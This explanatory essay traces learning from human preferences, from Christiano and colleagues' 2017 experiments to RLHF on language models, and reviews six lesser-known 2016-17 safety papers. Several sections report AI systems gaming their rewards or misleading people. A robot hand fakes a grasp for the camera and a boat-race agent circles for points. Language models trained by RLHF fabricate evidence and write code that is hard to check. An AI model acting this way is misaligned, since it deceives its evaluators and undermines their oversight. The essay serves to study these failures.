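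The reward model gives a number $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ to each step of a clip, where $o_t$ is what the agent observes and $a_t$ is what it does. To turn these numbers into a prediction, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that Bradley and Terry had published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the summed rewards of two clips, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

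$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}.$$

Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If the sums are 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the first clip. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the sum of $-\log \hat P$ over the choices people made, with a tie counting as half a choice for each clip. The predictions depend only on the gap between the two sums, so adding 5 to the reward of every step would not change them. The method therefore rescales the rewards before the agent uses them.

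People also press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which turns the 73% into

$$0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.708,$$

or 71%. The difference matters more when the clips are far apart. If the sums differ by 10, the plain formula puts the chance of the unexpected answer at about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip would pull hard on the reward model. With the error term that chance never falls below 5%. The correction suits mistakes that go in random directions. It does nothing about a mistake that most people make in the same way, because the reward model learns that mistake as part of what people want.

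The method fits three reward models, each to a different random sample of the answers, and the agent's reward is the average of their predictions. The software draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and shows people the pairs on which the three models disagree most.

In the preprint, but not in the shorter NIPS version, Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of the cooperative game, one where the person can only state preferences. But their agent never reasons about the person. It maximises the average of the models' reward estimates, and disagreement between the models affects only which clips people see. The agent therefore lacks the incentive to defer that uncertainty gives the robot in the off-switch game.

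### Robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues used tasks with a known reward function, which they hid from the agent, so that they could measure its success. In the robot simulator, an episode normally ends when the robot falls over, which would by itself tell the agent something about the task, so they removed these endings. They also covered the score on the Atari screen.

Most of the human feedback came from contractors, who got a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. They were told to select the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. An answer took three to five seconds on average, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

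Christiano and colleagues compared the results with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward and with training on *synthetic labels*, which came from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Runs behind each curve for synthetic labels or true reward | 5 | 3 |
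| Runs behind each curve for human labels | 1 | 1 |
| Result with human labels | From half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, and better on one task | Mostly similar to synthetic labels or slightly worse, with one clear failure and one clear success |

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a reward, which makes learning easier. Human labels clearly beat synthetic ones on the Ant task, apparently because the contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

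The Atari games were harder. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true score. On Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on synthetic labels never did as well as those trained on the true score, but they still improved a good deal. Agents trained on 5,500 comparisons by contractors often performed about as well as agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels, or 40% fewer.

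The clear failure was Qbert, in which the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them. An agent that learned from contractors' choices never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent scores by overtaking other cars, which it rarely does through random exploration. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent that learned from them did better than one trained on the true score with the same kind of algorithm.

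Each of these results with human labels comes from a single run. Training on a learned reward was less stable than ordinary reinforcement learning, so one run could easily be lucky or unlucky. An author also stood in for the contractors on two robot tasks, and one contractor on a third didn't follow the usual labelling schedule. The repeated runs with synthetic labels are good evidence that the algorithm works, but the evidence about how well it works with real people is weaker.

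### Backflips, and how much people had to watch

The method is most useful for behaviour that has no reward function. Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers gave the feedback for these three tasks themselves, so the results don't show what non-experts can teach. In OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and Ray reported that they had also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips, which worked but produced a much less elegant backflip than the comparisons did.

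Published statements differ on how much of an agent's behaviour people had to see. In the abstract of the conference paper, Christiano and colleagues put it at less than 1%. In the abstract on the proceedings website, Christiano and colleagues put it at about 0.1%, as did Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, a post on DeepMind's website. The experimental details favour the first figure. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, and people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which comes to

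$$\frac{5{,}500 \times 2 \times 25}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.55\%.$$

For the backflip, people compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips. That is 45 minutes of video from about 70 hours of the agent's experience, or roughly 1%. The 0.1% figure fits the paper's looser claim to have cut the need for human interaction by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", but it is several times too low for either of these cases.

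Training an agent from human comparisons is affordable. According to the preprint, computing for one Atari agent cost about \$25, and five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage would cost about \$36. Giving direct human feedback on every step would have taken hundreds of hours or more.

### What happened without each part

Christiano and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels. Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, instead of throughout, could produce bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned not to lose points but never learned to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Leike, Martic and Legg explained that as the agent explores, it reaches situations that nobody has judged. If the reward model overestimates their value, the agent heads straight for them. People can correct the estimate by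 continuing to judge new clips.

Asking about the clips on which the reward models disagreed helped less than expected, and on some tasks it was worse than asking about random clips. Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varies a lot, but neither was consistently better on Atari. The reward model learned much more from clips than from single frames. It learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips, and people needed some time to understand even a very short one, so Christiano and colleagues chose clips of one to two seconds.

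### What was new

Learning from preferences wasn't new in 2017. Akrour and colleagues had used the same basic approach in 2012 and 2014, on small problems where they could assume that the reward was a simple function of hand-written features. They asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. Wilson and colleagues had used clips in 2012, but never with real people. In Knox and Stone's TAMER system, a trainer watches the agent act and rates its behavior, which is practical only if the agent learns quickly.

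In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues claimed only to have scaled learning from human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and much more complex behaviour. Two of the three reviewers whose comments NIPS posted thought that this was incremental. That is a fair criticism of the algorithm, but the paper also gave good reason to think that a few hours of ordinary people's judgements could train a large neural network, which earlier work had left open.

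### From clips to text

In the next step, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using both human comparisons and expert demonstrations.

The move to language came a year later. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had already trained to predict text. The team included Christiano and two of his 2017 co-authors, Amodei and Tom Brown. People read a piece of text with four possible continuations and picked the best, and a reward model learned from their picks as before. If $r(x,y)$ is its score for continuation $y$ of text $x$, the language model trained on

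$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $\rho$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the new one and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If training makes a sentence 100 times as likely as it was, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the sentence loses 0.46 points. The penalty keeps the model close to ordinary language, where the reward model's scores mean something. Without it, a model rewarded for cheerful text would drift into incoherence.

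Training on 5,000 comparisons was enough for a model to write cheerful or vividly descriptive continuations that evaluators preferred to the original model's at least 86% of the time. The summarization models were trained on 60,000 comparisons. They mostly copied whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant opening text. Evaluators preferred these summaries to ones people had written, but not to the article's first three sentences.

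Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Some labellers may also have looked for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy. The problem seen in Pong also recurred. For one set of summaries, evaluators preferred the model whose training included fresh comparisons 71% of the time, and the model trained without them often wrote inaccurate summaries. Fresh comparisons made no difference for style.

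Labelling text is also less reliable than it may seem. When the researchers judged the same four options, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers on only 38% of the cheerful continuations and 46% of the summaries. Ziegler and colleagues warned that it was dangerous to test a model on the same people whose choices had trained it. A model can do well on such a test by learning to please those people, even if their judgments are wrong.

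OpenAI returned to summaries in 2020, and in 2022 it applied the method to InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows users' instructions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) called this approach, by then known as RLHF, the most popular method of *post-training*, the stage after a model has learned to predict text.

The basic design is still used: people compare outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to score well on the reward model. Unlike in the Atari experiments, the agent is now a language model that has already been trained on a great deal of text, and the comparisons often come from large existing collections, such as votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and choose one. A model trained against votes from an old collection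 resembles the Pong agent whose feedback stopped early, and it needs a penalty like the one Ziegler and colleagues used to limit the damage.

### When people approve of wrong answers

The method rewards whatever people approve of, and people can be fooled. In one of OpenAI's experiments in the first year, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Because the researchers could see the trick, they could easily fix it by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about a theoretical paper, describes a proof that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail when evaluators see only part of what happens.

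Wen and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models, using what they described as a standard training procedure. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The models had 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one using a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other using a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes.

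| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, from judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training, the question-answering models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the tests evaluators thought of while failing others. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test. Evaluators spent slightly more time on the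 trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, the models misled people much less often.

This looked like strong evidence, and other researchers cited it as a natural example of a model learning to mislead. In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disputed that reading in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code had cut the question-answering passages from about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. According to a check with another language model, about 86–88% of the questions were then impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could only reward answers for being plausible, not for being correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model answered almost every question with the same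 letter.

They then re-ran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with full passages, a newer model and written-out reasoning. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. With the newer model and the shortened passages, correctness hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result.

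The first team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that popular training software commonly cuts text, and that a judge who can't see the passage stands in for a person with no time to check it. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended. But a person who can't check everything still sees something, and their paper hadn't mentioned that the text was cut or that the judge couldn't see the passage. The question-answering results are best read as showing what happens when neither the model nor its judge has the information needed to be right. That can happen in practice, but it is a narrower finding than the original one.

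The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the code had cut short roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. However, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, and they did not re-run the experiment. A different weakness is that the training used no human feedback. The model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because Wen and colleagues had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. So the experiment shows that a model trained against a weak check will learn to pass it, and that people who use similar checks will then believe the model.

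Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that optimising human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that commercial systems that learned from users' reactions have already misled people. They doubt that the same applies to training on the judgements of paid annotators, whom a company can give the full text, clear instructions and enough time.

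Annotators will have more trouble as models take on work that is harder to check. Other models could help them by criticising answers or writing extra tests, or researchers could look inside the model for signs of deception. Wen and colleagues tried looking inside with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on the programs from their own experiment.

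## Less-known main-track safety papers of 2016 and 2017

The reward models that Christiano and colleagues trained only estimated what people wanted, and where an estimate was too high, the agent pursued the overrated behavior. Six other papers from 2016 and 2017, much less famous than the four headline papers, deal with related problems: wrong rewards, people whose choices don't match their wishes, agents that have to predict each other, and models whose accuracy nobody can check. Several hardly mention safety, and in one the only hint of it is where two of its authors worked.

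### When the observed reward is wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, covered several kinds of failure with one definition. An agent in a boat-racing game had learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. A house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. A more intelligent agent might hijack the channel that delivers its reward, which researchers call *wireheading*. Even a robot that learns by watching a person, as in the cooperative game, might keep misreading what she does in one room and conclude that she wants to stay there.

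In each case, the reward that the agent observes differs from the one its designers meant. Everitt and colleagues therefore added a corruption function $C$ to the ordinary MDP. If the true reward in state $s$ is $\dot r$, the agent observes

$$\hat r = C_s(\dot r),$$

with both rewards between 0 and 1. In the shower, $C$ turns every reward into 1, and in most other places it changes nothing. The agent sees only $\hat r$, but its regret is the amount of *true* reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start.

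If the corruption could take any form, no agent could do well in every possible world. Each world has a mirror world where every true reward $\dot r$ becomes $1 - \dot r$ and the corruption hides the change. The agent observes the same things in both, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to the number of steps. If it earns 90 over 100 steps in one world, it earns 10 in the other. Everitt and colleagues used this to prove that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The robot might suspect that the reward in the shower is false, but it can't rule out that the shower reward is true and the reward for baking cakes is false.

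As they acknowledged, the result isn't surprising, because without some restriction the observed reward has no connection to the true one. They then assumed that at most $q$ states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that states with high reward are common. Even under these assumptions, two natural agents can fail. One maximises observed reward. The other treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, and Everitt and colleagues described the cooperative game as one way of building it. In some environments where $n$ states might be corrupt but only two are, both agents lose $1 - 1/n$ per step in the long run. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The second agent fails because it never learns which states are corrupt, so it settles in whichever state looks best. Uncertainty about the objective isn't enough to protect an agent that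 can't check its evidence.

One way around the problem is to let the agent learn about a state from other states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can learn the shower's reward only by standing in it, where its sensor fails. Asking someone in the kitchen would give it a second opinion. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. At most $q$ of those states can give a wrong reward, so the majority is right, and three are enough if only one state is corrupt.

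By this test, ordinary reinforcement learning fails whenever there is any corruption. Learning from stories passes under fairly realistic assumptions, since a robot can hear a story about a shower almost anywhere. So does occasional careful evaluation by a person in a safe place such as the lab. The cooperative game is borderline, because a person's actions mostly give the robot information about states near its own. The proof covers only errors that depend on where the agent is when it makes the observation, so a majority vote would confirm a mistake that people make everywhere, such as believing that the robot should stand in the shower.

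The other way round uses randomness and needs no extra information. A *quantilising* agent, an idea that Jessica Taylor had proposed in 2016, explores every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward is at least $\delta$, and stays there. With the best choice of $\delta$, its regret per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06. An agent that insists on the highest reading will find the corrupt state, while one that picks at random from many good states will probably miss it. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent willing to give up that much would mostly be choosing among ways to win.

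Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid. It had one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. The other tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives average rewards over 100 runs of a million steps.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning, observed reward | Q-learning, true reward | Quantilising, $\delta = 0.2$, true reward | Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$, true reward |
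|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Q-learning observed high rewards but received almost no true reward. The quantilising agent did much better when there were several goal tiles, though its results varied widely because each run could end on a good tile or the bad one. With one goal tile and $\delta = 0.8$, the value the theory recommends for a grid of this size, it did almost as badly as Q-learning. The bound doesn't apply to that grid, which doesn't meet the assumption that high rewards are common.

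*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) is the only one of the six papers that clearly names long-term risk in its own text. Its conclusion cites Bostrom and warns that reward corruption "may have disastrous consequences for highly intelligent agents". The grant it acknowledges came from the Australian Research Council, a general science funder. IJCAI accepted the paper for a track called AI and Autonomy, so its main-track status needs a qualification, but it appeared in the conference's proceedings, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites it from there.

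### A reward function written for the wrong world

Everitt and colleagues asked what an agent can do about a faulty reward signal. *Inverse Reward Design* (NIPS 2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, considers a designer whose reward function works in the situations she has in mind but fails elsewhere. For example, she might want a robot to fetch gold and test it on maps with only dirt and grass. Her reward function has no penalty for lava because she never thought of it, so a robot that takes the function literally will walk into lava if it later encounters some.

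Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that the designer probably chose a function that produced good behaviour on her own maps. If $w^{*}$ stands for the weights she really puts on gold, grass and so on, and $\tilde w$ for the weights she wrote down, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^{*}) \propto e^{\beta\, w^{*} \cdot \phi(\tilde w)}.$$

Here $\phi(\tilde w)$ counts the gold, dirt and grass that a robot following $\tilde w$ would meet on the training maps, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the robot a distribution over the reward functions she might have meant. The robot ends up fairly sure about grass, but because the training maps had no lava, it is as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

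The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose a shortcut crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, while a detour crosses nine squares of dirt. The written reward function gives a penalty of 1 for each dirt square and 0 for each lava square, so the total penalty is 4 for the shortcut and 9 for the detour. If the robot assigns a 10% probability to the true lava penalty being 20 per square, the shortcut's expected penalty is $4 + 2 \times 2 = 8$, still lower than the detour's. A robot that plans for the worst reward function it considers possible gives the shortcut a penalty of 44 and takes the detour.

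In the simulations, robots that planned in this way were better at avoiding terrain the designer hadn't foreseen than robots that followed her reward function literally. The drawback is that the robot avoids lava only because it is new, so it would avoid a harmless new surface just as much.

*Inverse Reward Design* addresses side effects and reward hacking, two of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which it cites. Its acknowledgements are a clearer sign of long-term aims, since they name the Center for Human-Compatible AI (Russell's research centre at Berkeley) and the Open Philanthropy Project.

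Researchers extended the method within a year. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a way to combine separate reward functions, one written for each environment, so that the designer doesn't have to find one that works in all of them. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues had the system choose the most informative comparisons between reward functions for the designer to make. Their version substantially outperformed the original in test environments, and could infer a complicated reward function from questions about simple ones.

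### People who act against their own wishes

In their AAAI paper, which uses the example of a reluctant smoker, Evans and colleagues modeled two systematic kinds of human error: false beliefs, and plans that people make and then abandon. Researchers usually assumed that people's errors were random.

They modeled the abandoned plans with *hyperbolic discounting*, which psychologists and economists had long studied. A reward $d$ steps away counts for only $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. Someone with $k = 1$ takes \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, because the \$110 is worth only \$55 to her today. Offered \$100 on day 30 or \$110 on day 31 well in advance, she prefers to wait for the \$110, but when day 30 arrives she changes her mind and takes the \$100.

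In the paper's main example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café and ends up in a doughnut shop on the way, although another branch of the same shop was nearer to where she started. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her and a doughnut 4. The café is six steps away, the nearest doughnut shop three, and the branch on her route four. At the start, the café feels worth $10/7 \approx 1.4$ and the nearest doughnut $4/4 = 1$, so she sets off for the café. Four steps later, the doughnut in front of her feels worth 4 and the café, two steps further on, $10/3 \approx 3.3$, so she goes into the doughnut shop.

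Evans and colleagues call Alice *naive* because she doesn't foresee this. Beth, who has the same tastes, is *sophisticated* and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If that route has seven steps, it feels worth $10/8 = 1.25$ to her at the start, which is still more than going straight for a doughnut.

An observer who assumes that Alice chooses well has trouble explaining her walk, since a doughnut lover would have gone to the nearer branch. An observer who allows for temptation can learn about her preferences from the walk. With the distances above, a naive walker behaves like Alice only if the café is worth between 1.75 and 3 times as much as a doughnut. Their program infers all its unknowns at once, including the person's tastes, beliefs, impatience and type, and gives a probability to each combination.

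They compared the program's inferences with people's. Of 120 people who knew that the walker preferred the café, most gave their highest ratings to explanations that mentioned giving in to temptation or avoiding it. People given no background information more often suggested that the walker didn't know about the nearer shop or preferred the other one, and the program's three most likely explanations matched theirs. In the last experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, while a model without temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts.

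Of the 50 people, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of seven points. This near-even split is weak evidence that people infer a preference for the café despite the doughnuts, although it fits the program's uncertainty. Human judges are also an odd standard for a method meant to find out what people really want, and Evans and colleagues listed alternatives to that standard as a priority.

Their paper doesn't mention long-term risk, and its only links to the topic are its Future of Life Institute grant and their statements elsewhere. The problem soon came up in other safety papers. Everitt and colleagues cited the paper on the danger that an irrational person could systematically mislead a robot in the cooperative game. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studied a simpler version, in which people make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts.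 It found that such decisions can make people's preferences easier to identify, even when they don't decide optimally.

### Counting the mistakes

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour in one task is compatible with infinitely many reward functions. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, NIPS 2017) uses many tasks to narrow them down. In each task the person maximises $\theta_{*} + R$. The agent knows $R$, the goal of the current task, such as parking the car. The reward $\theta_{*}$ represents what she cares about in every task, such as not boxing in her neighbours, and she can't state it fully.

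The agent learns quickly if it can design the tasks. For each state $s$, a task gives the human a choice between staying in $s$, which is worth $\theta_{*}(s)$ plus a known bonus, and moving to a reference state worth 0. If she stays, the sum is at least 0, and if she leaves, it is at most 0. The next task changes the bonus so that her choice halves the remaining range for $\theta_{*}(s)$. Starting from a range of −1 to 1, seven demonstrations determine the value to within 0.01. Each demonstration covers all the states, so the number needed doesn't grow with the number of states.

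Usually the agent can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues then had it propose a course of action for each one. If the proposal falls short of the best by more than $\epsilon$, the person is "surprised" and shows what she would have done. The agent keeps a region of possible values of $\theta_{*}$, in the shape of an ellipsoid, and acts as if the centre were right. Each surprise rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre, and the agent fits a new, smaller ellipsoid around the rest. Values close to the truth always survive, so the region can shrink only so far. If $\theta_{*}$ has $d$ unknown components, the total number of mistakes is at most

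$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}.$$

For ten components and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that comes to about 1,065 mistakes, no matter how many tasks follow and even if an adversary picks them. They also proved that in the worst case any method makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to $d \log(1/\epsilon)$, so a better algorithm could reduce the mistakes but not eliminate them.

The bound limits the number of serious mistakes but not how bad each one is. It also depends on the person noticing them. Amin and colleagues wrote that a shortfall she fails to notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable for parking, but much less so for the long-term problem, where people may notice the harm too late to correct it. Amin and colleagues' model also requires her demonstrations to be optimal, an assumption Evans and colleagues had dropped.

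*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) says in its introduction that its results bear on AI safety, and it cites Bostrom, Russell and colleagues, and Amodei and colleagues on misspecified rewards. It says that such articles mostly discuss broad ethical concerns and research directions, whereas it offers mathematics and algorithms. It doesn't describe any long-term risk itself. Amin and colleagues proposed combining their approach with the game from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which had only one environment and so still couldn't identify the reward. The paper is cited mainly by specialists in identifying rewards, in papers such as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

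### Agents that have to predict each other

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solved a problem from game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players in an endlessly repeated game who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the best response to those beliefs. They showed that if each player starts by giving some probability, however small (the *grain of truth*), to the strategies the others really use, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

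A player's beliefs have a grain of truth if they include what the other players are really doing. This is hard to ensure because the other players are also reasoning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects each round. Consider the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any mixture of these is another one of them, so if both players expect such strategies, each player's beliefs include the other's actual strategy. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response no longer belongs to the set, and each player's beliefs leave out what the other is really doing. Before 2016, researchers knew of classes of strategies with a grain of truth only for small examples like the first set.

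Leike and colleagues built a class that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about that class. They used a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions of the form "does program $T$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. Such questions can lead to a version of the liar paradox. If a program asks the oracle which of two outputs it is more likely to give and then gives the other one, any fixed answer is false. A reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$. If it tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the coin toss is a valid answer. An agent with access to the oracle can then reason about a world that contains other agents as powerful as itself.

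No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate one ever more closely, though there is no way to tell how close the approximation is at any point.

A grain of truth isn't enough for players to learn to respond well to each other if they don't know what game they are in. In matching pennies, one player wins when the two coins match and the other wins when they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the second always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three but could win them all by always playing heads, and the second could win them all by playing the opposite of the first's pattern. Neither tries anything else if each started out nearly certain that deviating would end all future reward. Leike and colleagues proved that this can't last if the players use *Thompson sampling*, which means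 drawing one hypothesis at random according to their beliefs and acting on it for a while. The players then explore enough for the probability that each is playing almost its best response to approach 1.

The full proofs of the multi-agent results are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A much longer version of the conference paper appeared as *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). It credits the conference paper with the first solution of the grain of truth problem. It also gives a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, which it says the conference paper had not fully and correctly stated or proved because of its focus on unknown games, and therefore on Thompson sampling.

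The 2016 paper never mentions AI risk and names no funder. Its only sign of a connection to AI risk is that Taylor and Fallenstein worked at MIRI. MIRI was presumably interested because a theory in which every agent is smarter than everything around it can't describe a world with several very capable AI systems. Krakovna included the paper among the year's safety papers.

### Measuring errors without an answer key

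A model that does well on the data it was trained for may fail somewhere new, and finding out usually takes somebody who knows the right answers. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, a NIPS paper, estimated a model's error from new examples with no answers attached. ("Risk" in the title means a model's average error, and has nothing to do with catastrophe.)

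Their method needs three sources of evidence about each example that are independent of one another once the right answer is fixed. In the simplest case, three classifiers each answer yes or no, both answers are equally common, and each classifier is as accurate on one as on the other. If classifier $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, then for independent errors the agreement rate of two of them is

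$$\tfrac12\bigl(1 + (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)\bigr).$$

Suppose the first and second agree on 74% of examples, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Subtracting one half and doubling gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

The first classifier is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the others, all without labeled examples.

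The square root can be positive or negative, so the same agreement rates would appear if the classifiers were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Steinhardt and Liang gave the example of a test in which somebody has swapped the meanings of the digits 0 and 1, which no amount of unlabelled data could reveal. Their method assumes that the higher accuracies are the true ones.

Learning from agreement goes back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. Steinhardt and Liang extended it from right-or-wrong answers to the graded probabilities that modern models produce, and to sequences of linked predictions. They could also use the estimated error to train a model. The number of examples needed grows with the number of possible answers, but doesn't depend on how many parameters the model has or how much the new data differ from the old.

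The method relies on the independence assumption. If the three classifiers all made the same mistakes, they would agree perfectly and the method would report perfect accuracy. Steinhardt and Liang showed how to relax the assumption when the dependence comes from known subgroups, such as different ways of writing the digit 4.

They presented the work as a contribution to "reliable machine learning systems" and did not mention more powerful future AI. It is connected to safety through Steinhardt, who had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where the last of the five problems is how a system behaves in conditions that differ from its training. Of the six papers, the Steinhardt paper has the weakest claim to be called long-term safety work, and Krakovna left it off her list from NIPS 2016.

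Her list does include a main-conference paper closer to the subject, on safe exploration, by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause. Their algorithm explores an unknown environment without entering situations it can't get out of. Orseau and Armstrong had assumed in their proofs for Q-learning that there were no such situations.

### Why they drew less notice

Judging from the papers themselves, one reason they are less known is probably that a reader looking for work on long-term risk would not have recognised most of them. Four of the six present their problem as one about preferences, games, test error or reward design, and Amin and colleagues gave safety only a few sentences in their introduction. To recognise the others as safety work, readers needed to know who had written or funded them.

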